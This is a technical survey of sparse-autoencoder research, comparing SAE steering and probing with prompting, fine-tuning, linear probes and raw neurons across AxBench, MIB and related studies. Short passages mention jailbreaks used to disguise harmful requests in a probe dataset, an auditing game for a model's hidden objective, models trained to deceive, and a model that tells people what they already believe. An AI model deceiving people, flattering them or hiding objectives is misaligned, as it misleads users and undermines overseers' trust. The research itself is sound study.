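Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. The same direction must therefore work for both detecting the concept and producing it. DiffMean computes its direction only from the contrast between two sets of text, so the direction can include other differences between them, such as writing style. Once trained, ReFT-r1 steers as DiffMean does, by adding $\alpha w$.

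An SAE needs no examples at this stage. Each concept came from the Neuronpedia label of an SAE latent, so Wu and colleagues used that latent's encoder to detect the concept and steered by adding its decoder direction to the model's activations.

For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini writes a prompt telling Gemma to refer to the concept even where it seems out of place, and this prompt goes before the instruction. The fine-tuning baselines use only the positive examples. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA and LoReFT keep the original weights fixed; LoRA trains small matrices that are added to them, and LoReFT learns a small transformation of the activations.

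### The steering score

In the steering test, the model answers ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of general user requests. GPT-4o mini then grades each response in three separate steps, giving 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

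A response with grades 2, 2 and 1 scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. If any grade is zero, the overall score is zero, so grades of 2, 2 and 0 score 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33.

This scoring is strict because a model could ignore the concept and answer the question well, or repeat words related to the concept and ignore the question, and neither counts as steering. Wu and colleagues had tried asking the judge for one combined grade, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the response followed the instruction.

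In one AxBench example, Gemma-2-9B is asked to explain natural selection, and the target concept is positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences. With prompting, the model compared evolution to a sculptor at work and received grades of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 1.5. With the SAE, it wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and praised the number of participants, as if reviewing an event, and received grades of 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2.

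Steering has no effect if the strength $\alpha$ is too low and ruins the answer if it is too high, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for every concept. They chose the one with the best overall score on five of the ten instructions, then reported its score on the other five. Using the same instructions for both steps would have inflated the reported score, because the best of 14 scores is partly due to luck.

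Five instructions are a small sample for choosing a steering strength, especially since Gemma's answers vary from run to run. The procedure will sometimes pick a poor strength, which lowers the steering methods' scores somewhat. Prompting and fine-tuning are not affected because they have no strength to choose.

### What Wu and colleagues found

The table gives the average scores for steering and detection, followed by the steering scores at each layer. The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

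| Method | Steering average | Detection average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
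| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent chosen with training data | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts per layer on the smaller model, because of its cost. The word-counting classifier scored 0.914 on detection.

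Prompting improved from about 0.7 to 1.07 on the larger model, while the scores for LoRA and the SAEs stayed roughly the same. Prompting's average across the four layers is still less than half of the maximum, which is not surprising when the task is to work UI layout attributes into an answer about something else.

ReFT-r1 scored higher than the SAEs on 81.8% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win. DiffMean beat the SAEs on only 58.7% of concepts, and DiffMean and the SAEs were nearly level at the later layer of each model.

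Methods that detected concepts well did not necessarily steer well. A linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled training examples to pick the best-detecting SAE latent for each concept, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering became slightly worse. Most of the SAE's deficit in detection therefore came from selecting latents by their Neuronpedia labels.

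AxBench also tested an SAE steering method from earlier work by Anthropic, which clamps the latent to a fixed value instead of adding a direction. Clamping averaged 0.088, about half the score of addition, so the choice of addition did not put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

SAEs still offer thousands of directions without labelled examples. Wu and colleagues tried to narrow this advantage by training a generator model to produce a ReFT-r1 direction from a concept description. On concepts the generator had not seen, its directions scored 0.415 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.466 on Gemma-2-9B, both at layer 20, compared with 0.151 and 0.191 for the SAEs. Training the generator required about 16,000 trained directions, but a user can then add a concept with only a description.

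### Choosing latents by what they make the model write

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) offers an explanation for the gap between detection and steering. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input text, while others mainly make particular words more likely in the output. Researchers usually choose latents by the text that activates them, which is a poor guide to how they affect the output.

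Their method looks at the effect directly. It converts a latent's decoder direction into scores over the model's vocabulary and keeps the 20 highest-scoring tokens. It then runs the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified, and finds which of the 20 tokens ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word. With $r$ for that token's rank, $p$ for its probability and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary, the output score is approximately

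$$S_{\text{out}} \approx \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\, p$$

The exact version subtracts the same quantity for the unaltered model, but that quantity is close to zero when the opening is neutral. No examples of the concept are needed.

For example, a latent at layer 8 of the smaller model activates on the word "primary" but has an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no visible effect at low strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from the word "primary". By contrast, a latent at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 promotes forms of the word "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents in the first half of the network mostly had output scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third.

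Arad and colleagues then ran the AxBench concepts for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. When they left out latents with output scores below 0.1, the rest averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Arad and colleagues call this a nearly threefold improvement.

However, their own run without the filter had already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31. The filter multiplied the layer 20 score by 1.9 but the layer 31 score by only 1.2. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase over the original result occurred without the filter.

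Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, and sampled the model's answers at a lower temperature, which makes them less random. They averaged each grade over the five test instructions before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues computed a harmonic mean for each response and then averaged.

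This last change can raise the score substantially, and for a given set of grades it can never lower it. Suppose one response gets grades of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Under the original method, both responses score zero, so the average is zero. If the grades are averaged first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2, even though neither response succeeded.

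After filtering, the SAE average covers only concepts whose latents pass the threshold. Arad and colleagues copied the scores for LoRA and the other methods from the original paper, and those scores cover all 500 concepts. In a separate experiment across all layers, a threshold of just 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. A user whose concept belongs to one of the discarded latents would have to look for another latent or another method.

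They report that SAEs reached 90.7% of the best method's performance at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at the same layer, and comparing SAEs with it would give 87%. Neither percentage is very informative when the tests differ.

The comparison between their filtered and unfiltered runs is much more reliable because both use the same judge and averaging. It supports the claim that the output score helps identify latents that steer well. The evidence is weaker for small thresholds, since scores at layer 20 rose from 0.325 to 0.373 and then fell to 0.338 before jumping to 0.546 as the threshold increased.

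### Giving the latents new labels

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) instead replaced the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. These forums are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

For each latent, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and predicted a tag when that share exceeded a threshold. They scored each latent-tag pair with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions that are right) and recall (the share of tagged posts that are correctly predicted), after adjusting for how common the tag is. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, applied a light version of the output-score filter, and kept the 50 best pairs.

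They then steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by clamping the selected latents. They had tuned their procedure only at layer 32 and on seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were held-out tests. On several forums, SAE steering scored about as well as LoRA had in the original paper. Prompting also improved on the new concepts and still scored higher than SAE steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen say that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents, but the original paper describes choosing a strength for each concept. Both studies therefore tuned strength per latent. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned more carefully, with 20 strengths and 20 instructions per pair, and based each choice on 15 instructions instead of five.

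As a control, they also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' original Neuronpedia labels. The scores were largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues, so the new procedure alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The remaining explanations are better latents, easier concepts or both.

Easier concepts clearly explain part of the improvement. A model can work "China", "alcohol" or "dinosaur" into an answer far more easily than a statement about the nature of entities, and prompting also benefited from the change. But there is evidence that the latents were better too. On the concept grade alone, SAE steering scored nearly as well as prompting with the new labels, but clearly worse with the Neuronpedia labels. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

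The output-score filter helped only modestly here, even though it is the whole method in the earlier reply. Latent-tag pairs that worked well for recognizing a topic also worked well for producing it. This is surprising because choosing latents by detection did not help steering at all in AxBench. A difference in selection may partly explain this: Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best pairs from thousands of latents, while Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on a fixed list.

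Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good steering when they tried the method on another model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a public collection of SAEs for it.

### Whether the numbers are comparable

The table sets out what changed on Gemma-2-9B, the only model that all three studies used for AxBench scores.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the SAE average | All 500 per layer | Those among the 500 whose latents pass the filter | The 50 best pairs of latent and tag |
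| Source of labels | Neuronpedia | Neuronpedia | Tags by Stack Exchange users |
| Labelled data for choosing latents | None in the main result | None | Tagged posts |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Choice of strength | 14 options, five instructions | 14 options, five instructions | 20 options, 15 instructions |
| How the SAE steers | Adds the latent's direction | Raises the latent's value and decodes | Clamps the latent's value |
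| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini (the paper also mentions GPT-4o) |
| LoRA score | Own experiment | Copied from Wu and colleagues | Copied from Wu and colleagues |

The SAE scores from the two replies should not be ranked against the original LoRA score. Both replies select concepts that suit the SAE, then compare its score with LoRA's average on a list that was not selected to suit LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their own concepts, so their finding that prompting still outperforms the SAE is a fair comparison. To compare the SAE fairly with LoRA, they would have had to train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags, where its score might also have improved.

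### The dispute over a fair test

Wu and colleagues tested SAEs roughly as a practitioner would use them. Someone who wants to steer with a Gemma Scope SAE can look up a concept on Neuronpedia, pick the latent with that label and increase its activation. If this works badly, it is a problem for the user, whatever the cause.

The result is much weaker evidence about the latents themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas, and that this at least partly explains the low scores. The two replies support this. An SAE contains many latents that steer poorly and some that steer well, and its published labels are a poor way to tell them apart.

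The original test gave SAEs an advantage in one way, because every concept came from an SAE's own list of labels and so always had a latent that supposedly matched it. A developer who wants a model to flatter users less, for example, might not find such a latent.

A fairer test of SAEs at their best would fix the list of concepts in advance and search all the SAE's latents for each one, using the same 144 examples as the other methods and judging candidate latents by their effect on the output. Any concept without a working latent would count as a failure. Neither reply ran this test. Arad and colleagues kept the original list but dropped the difficult cases, and Jørgensen and Hansen derived their list from the latents.

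Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because Gemma was trained to follow instructions, whereas they describe steering as controlled damage to the model. They accept that this is no excuse in a practical application, since a user wants the concept in the answer and doesn't care how it got there.

The complaint has more force when researchers steer to find out what a latent does. If amplifying a latent labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label, which a prompt about baseball could not supply. For this purpose, the useful comparison is with random latents or wrong labels, and it is irrelevant whether steering loses to prompting.

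AxBench also does not test some of the reasons for wanting an alternative to prompts. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around instructions with jailbreaks and that it is hard to see why a prompt works. The benchmark only measures how well a cooperative model includes a concept, which is where prompting should be strongest. A method that scores below prompting could still hold up better against a hostile user, but AxBench provides no evidence either way.

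The objection to prompting doesn't apply to ReFT-r1, which steers by adding one direction to the same activations at the same layer as the SAE. ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the SAE, but its direction was trained on labelled examples to produce the concept, while the SAE's was not.

### How far to trust the judge

All the steering scores depend on a language model judge's rating of a short text. Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes by the judge in their results. When they steered with a latent labelled "spain", the steered model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With "cavalry", the steered model started writing about a horse in answer to a question about a chicken, and again received 0.

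Jørgensen and Hansen print four of these mistakes. Three made no difference to the overall score, which would have been zero anyway because the response also received 0 for fluency or for following the instruction. Only the cavalry example would have received a higher overall score with a better concept grade. The four cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

In the paper by Wu and colleagues, one example of excessive steering is full of sunshine, laughter and joy but never mentions natural selection, which the question was about. Its printed grades are 0 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, almost the reverse of what a reader would expect. The example just before it has the same three grades, so these may be a copying error and not the judge's actual grades.

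An inaccurate judge can still rank methods correctly if it makes the same errors on all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether this holds for GPT-4o mini by comparing its grades with those of Danish undergraduates. The students were generally more lenient on some of the grades, but there was no clear sign that GPT-4o mini's grades were biased towards one steering method over another. The sample was small, so the trial could have missed a moderate bias.

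The design may bias the results, because GPT-4o mini wrote the training examples and steering prompts and also graded the outputs. It may give higher scores to methods that learn to insert concepts the way it does, which the SAEs had no chance to learn. This could somewhat raise the scores of prompting, fine-tuning and ReFT-r1. It is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.543 against 0.165, particularly since DiffMean used the same examples and gained little from them.

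### A later result with one vector per layer

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, used AxBench to test a "shift adapter", which learns one vector for each layer and adds it to the activations at every position, regardless of the input. On Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.87, compared with 0.21 for contrastive activation addition, which, like DiffMean, steers with the difference between average activations.

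The lower score is close to DiffMean's score on the same model in the original tables, so the two sets of results seem roughly compatible. If they are, 0.87 is higher than the 0.70 to 0.73 that prompting scored in those tables. This would be the first case covered here of steering beating prompting on AxBench, but it depends on comparing scores across papers, which has the same problems as it did for the SAE replies.

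Gröger and colleagues found a similar difference outside AxBench. They tested 18 models on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or returning only the last word of the input. The shift adapter scored an average of 0.68 for producing the desired behaviour, while the best of three methods that extract a vector from activations reached 0.17. They also tested LoRA adapters with only the part of each change that was the same for every input, which preserved about 85% of the benefit on average.

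Like SAEs and DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and the shift adapter steer by adding fixed vectors, but they train those vectors to produce the desired text and score much higher on AxBench. The simplicity of adding a fixed vector therefore probably doesn't explain the low scores of SAEs and DiffMean. The shift adapter's lead over ReFT-r1 may come partly from acting at every layer, since the single-direction methods in the original steering comparison, including ReFT-r1, act at only one.

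## Sparse autoencoders against plain probes and raw neurons

AxBench mainly tests steering. The other common use for an SAE is detection, where an ordinary probe is a strong baseline that takes little compute. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain information about a concept that the activations lack. They could still help if the SAE has already sorted the activations into meaningful concepts, because a probe would then have fewer accidental patterns to fit. This should matter most when training data is scarce or poor.

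Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 datasets.

### Would SAE probes improve the final choice?

Each dataset labels short or medium-length texts with the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a sentence is grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and took the last token's activation at the layer where ordinary probes worked best. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

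They selected latents for their SAE probes much as SAEBench's sparse probing test does, but used 16 or 128 of them. The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a neural network. The score was AUC, which AxBench also uses for detection.

Comparing average scores would not settle whether SAE probes are useful, because a method that is worse on average can still help if it does better on some tasks and the user can tell which ones. But choosing the best of many SAEs by test score would inflate the result, just as choosing AxBench's steering strengths that way would.

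Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked what SAE probes would add for someone who already has the other five methods. For each dataset, they picked whichever of the five scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes as a sixth option. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test. If logistic regression scored 0.92 on validation data and 0.91 on test data, while an SAE probe scored 0.93 and 0.89, someone with access to both would pick the SAE probe and get a test score 0.02 lower than with logistic regression.

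With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little improvement in such easy conditions, so they also tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain |
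| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful average gain |
| Shifted inputs | Translated or altered texts in eight datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse than logistic regression |

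In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data. A user could not rely on it to choose a method, so these conditions needed a direct comparison.

In one failure on shifted inputs, a latent that detects the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't activate on the French phrase at all. The latent tracked the English words more than the idea of a living room.

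### An advantage that shrank against a better baseline

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted the same approach, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%.

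But the ordinary probe in that comparison still saw only one token. They gave it access to the whole text as well, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe measures at that token. Adding this method to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%. The paper reports using 60 datasets in this experiment, but the three percentages would fit one, nine and four wins out of 46. With either total, the win rates differ by only a handful of datasets.

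Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels were more hopeful when they first described the project, in a post on over 60 datasets originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that they had repeatedly been misled by promising SAE results, whose gains disappeared once they had worked hard enough on a baseline. The negative result is more convincing because they had wanted SAEs to do better.

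Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, using the SAEs trained for SAEBench. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Matryoshka SAEs have a large lead on absorption, but they were not clearly better for probing.

### How the study became a SAEBench task

The code for the study is now a Python package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, which can test any SAE that loads in SAELens, a widely used SAE library. SAEBench added a version called sae-probes after its paper came out. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sae-probes differs from SAEBench's original sparse probing test mainly in using 113 datasets instead of five and in using logistic regression with a penalty that favours few non-zero weights. It sets the strength of that penalty by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and checking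 on the rest. The same paper found sae-probes the most reliable of the measures it tested.

The original study tested whether SAE probes add anything to ordinary ones, mostly using 16 or 128 latents. In SAEBench, sae-probes instead measures the accuracy of a probe on a few latents, such as one or five, and researchers use it to rank SAEs. The top-ranked SAE could therefore still be a worse choice than logistic regression on the raw activations. To check, researchers have to compare the SAE probe's accuracy with the ordinary probe's.

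### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a task closer to safety work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect when a user wants help with something harmful. Such requests counted as harmful even if they came with a jailbreak that got the model to comply.

The team tested how well the probes handled unfamiliar prompts. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others innocuous, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. The 3,850 prompts in the unfamiliar test set came from different collections and included two jailbreaks that were not in the training data, as well as new innocuous versions, such as a request to repeat the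 text in capitals.

A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant patterns.

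The Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own conversations, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap. The team also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information relevant to harmful intent.

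The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe benefited from the correction of a dataset flaw that an SAE had revealed. While building the dataset, the team noticed that one of the best latents for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this shortcut and others before the final comparison.

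### Why the team gave SAEs lower priority

Smith and colleagues say that the probing results alone would not have changed their plans. They also cite the 113-dataset study, the AxBench steering results, the earlier failure of SAEs to beat other unlearning methods, and known defects such as absorption. SAEs had outperformed proper baselines in a few comparisons, but mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, convincing successes should not be so hard to find.

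The team concluded that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs. They planned to work instead on comparing models, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

They still expected SAEs to be useful for finding faults in datasets and for exploring puzzling behaviour when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. An SAE for one model can also help find faults in data meant for another, because the faults are in the data. They thought further SAE research was worthwhile if it concentrated on known failures, and named Matryoshka SAEs as a promising example.

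Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this project and the 113-dataset study, so the two results are not fully independent, although the tasks and data were different.

Sam Marks, who co-invented the SHIFT procedure behind SAEBench's SCR measure, questioned the experiment in the comments on the post. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better probes. He thought the team had actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that. He would consider the test fair if a person read what the latents represent and removed the irrelevant ones.

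Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with OpenAI's o1 model in place of the person. It ranked eight latents by relevance, and they dropped the least relevant. On two of the three tasks, AUC on shifted inputs rose by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

The DeepMind team partly agreed with Marks. They had already written in their post that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But one of them replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent to find. Either way, the linear probe is the better choice for someone who has labelled examples and wants a detector.

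### MIB: comparing SAE latents with neurons

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with an even simpler alternative, a model's raw neurons, which are the individual entries of an activation. It tests whether SAE latents are better units for describing the model than these neurons.

Its four tasks are:

- working out that "Mary" completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to";
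- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt itself states;
- answering school science questions from a dataset called ARC.

Four of the models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The fifth appears to be one that Mueller and colleagues trained to solve the first task in a known way, so they could check the methods against the right answer.

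The first of MIB's two tracks concerns circuits, the parts of a model and the connections between them that do most of the work on a task. To score a circuit $C$, the benchmark replaces activations outside it with those from a different input and measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the preference between two answers, $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit with $f = 1$ fully reproduces the preference. MIB calculates $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. One of its two summary scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1. On the Mary-and-John task with Gemma, the method that did best overall scored 0.04 and random circuits scored 0.69.

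The second track tests how well SAEs and other methods find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, a person would carry a one when adding "17+25=" but not "30+47=". If a researcher has found the neurons or latents that hold the carried one, copying their values from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On most tasks, the score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. The track also includes the city questions from RAVEL.

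Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the best neurons and used the same procedure for SAE latents, so both selections used labelled data in the same way. The supervised method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions instead of selecting existing neurons or latents. It is closely related to the method that scored best in the original RAVEL study. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2 2B as percentages, averaged over layers.

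| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, colour questions | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| A city's continent | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| A city's language | 62 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| The carried one | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

The SAE latents never scored above the neurons in these averages, trailing by 9 to 12 points on answer positions but only 1 to 4 on facts about cities. At the best single layer, however, SAE latents were a point ahead on continent and language. Llama showed the same general pattern. These results suggest that SAE latents gave no advantage over neurons and were sometimes clearly worse.

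For Gemma, the scores for the carried one in addition are at chance. The methods may have missed this variable, or Gemma may add numbers without using it.

DAS had the usual advantage of a supervised method, and Geiger helped develop it. Neither concern applies to the comparison between neurons and latents. The benchmark's makers were not hostile to SAEs either. Mueller, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who all worked on MIB, also wrote the reply to AxBench that defends SAE steering.

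MIB has public leaderboards and a private test set, so it is harder to tune a method to the test than with a fully public suite.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

In all these comparisons, the experimenter chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful when a researcher has a question but doesn't know which concept will answer it. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that surprising headlines attract more clicks. An ordinary probe is little help here because it needs labels for a chosen concept.

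Peng and colleagues' main example is a study of which concepts predict how readers respond to news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about this subject get more clicks". Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The method also outperformed the same procedure without the SAE.

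This is direct evidence for the discovery claim, since it compares how well SAEs and alternatives find unknown concepts. However, the same five people wrote the headline study and the position paper.

Their other main example is a study that used a close relative of SAEs to examine how a language model writes rhymes. The model ended one line with "grab it" and the next with "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model started the second line. Further interventions supported the idea that the model had planned the rhyme. Few researchers would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that point in the text.

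Peng and colleagues add that discovery can tolerate flawed latents. Once a researcher has used a latent to find a candidate concept, they can label the texts for that concept and test the hypothesis without the SAE. In detection or steering, a flaw in the latent directly damages the result. This is a good argument about false leads, but it doesn't cover omissions. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, or has one that misses many examples, the researcher may never consider that concept.

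Kantamneni and colleagues had already compared how well SAEs and ordinary probes find unexpected problems in data. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. One SAE latent separated the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers found the same shortcut with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

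The second case was CoLA, an established collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent repeatedly classified sentences labelled grammatical as ungrammatical, and many of them were ungrammatical. Three large language models voted on 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression could also identify mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them.

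Kantamneni and colleagues count both cases as ones that simple methods can match. But the SAE revealed each problem first, and they turned to the ordinary probe when they already knew what to look for, which is easier than discovering the problem. The DeepMind team doubted that, with linear probes alone, they would have noticed their question-mark problem without reading through the data.

In the exchange with Marks, a DeepMind researcher said it was still unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than other techniques, particularly ones that need no access to the model's internals. Marks himself mentioned an auditing game in which investigators tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to SAEs. There is good evidence that SAEs can find things researchers weren't looking for, but mixed evidence that they do it better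 than simpler methods.

Marks did not think discovery was the main reason to study models' internals, and put it at perhaps 35% of the expected value. He was more interested in cases where the concept is known but nobody has the data that isolates it, which is needed to train a probe. SHIFT was meant for these cases, since it needs no gender labels. On the biographies task, deleting gendered words also worked well, which he accepted as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant doubted that such data would often be missing if researchers made a serious effort to create it. Marks gave the harder example of a model that tells people what they already believe instead of what it believes itself. This behavior is hard to isolate because the two answers are often the same.

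## Random controls: scores earned without learned features

Losing to plain probes or raw neurons is a practical problem for an SAE because people could use them instead. A random control, which is used only for comparison, is an SAE with key parts fixed at random values. It shows how much of a score depends on learning those parts. If a high score is evidence that training has found features in the model, a control that could not find them should score much lower.

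*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) compared trained SAEs with three such controls. Its abstract reports scores of 0.87 for the controls against 0.90 for trained SAEs on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test). The control scores come from two different controls, both of which could still learn a good deal, so they are weaker evidence against these three of SAEBench's eight measures than they appear.

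### Three ways to freeze an SAE

The three controls restrict either the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which holds the latents' directions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent keeps a random direction, while the encoder trains as usual.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each latent stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
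- **Soft-frozen decoder:** a latent's direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Korznikov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and also tested layer 19 of that model and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, with 80, 115, 160, 225 or 320 active at a time. Each SAE trained on 500 million tokens of web text. At 160 active latents, they ran every version with three random seeds (sets of random starting values).

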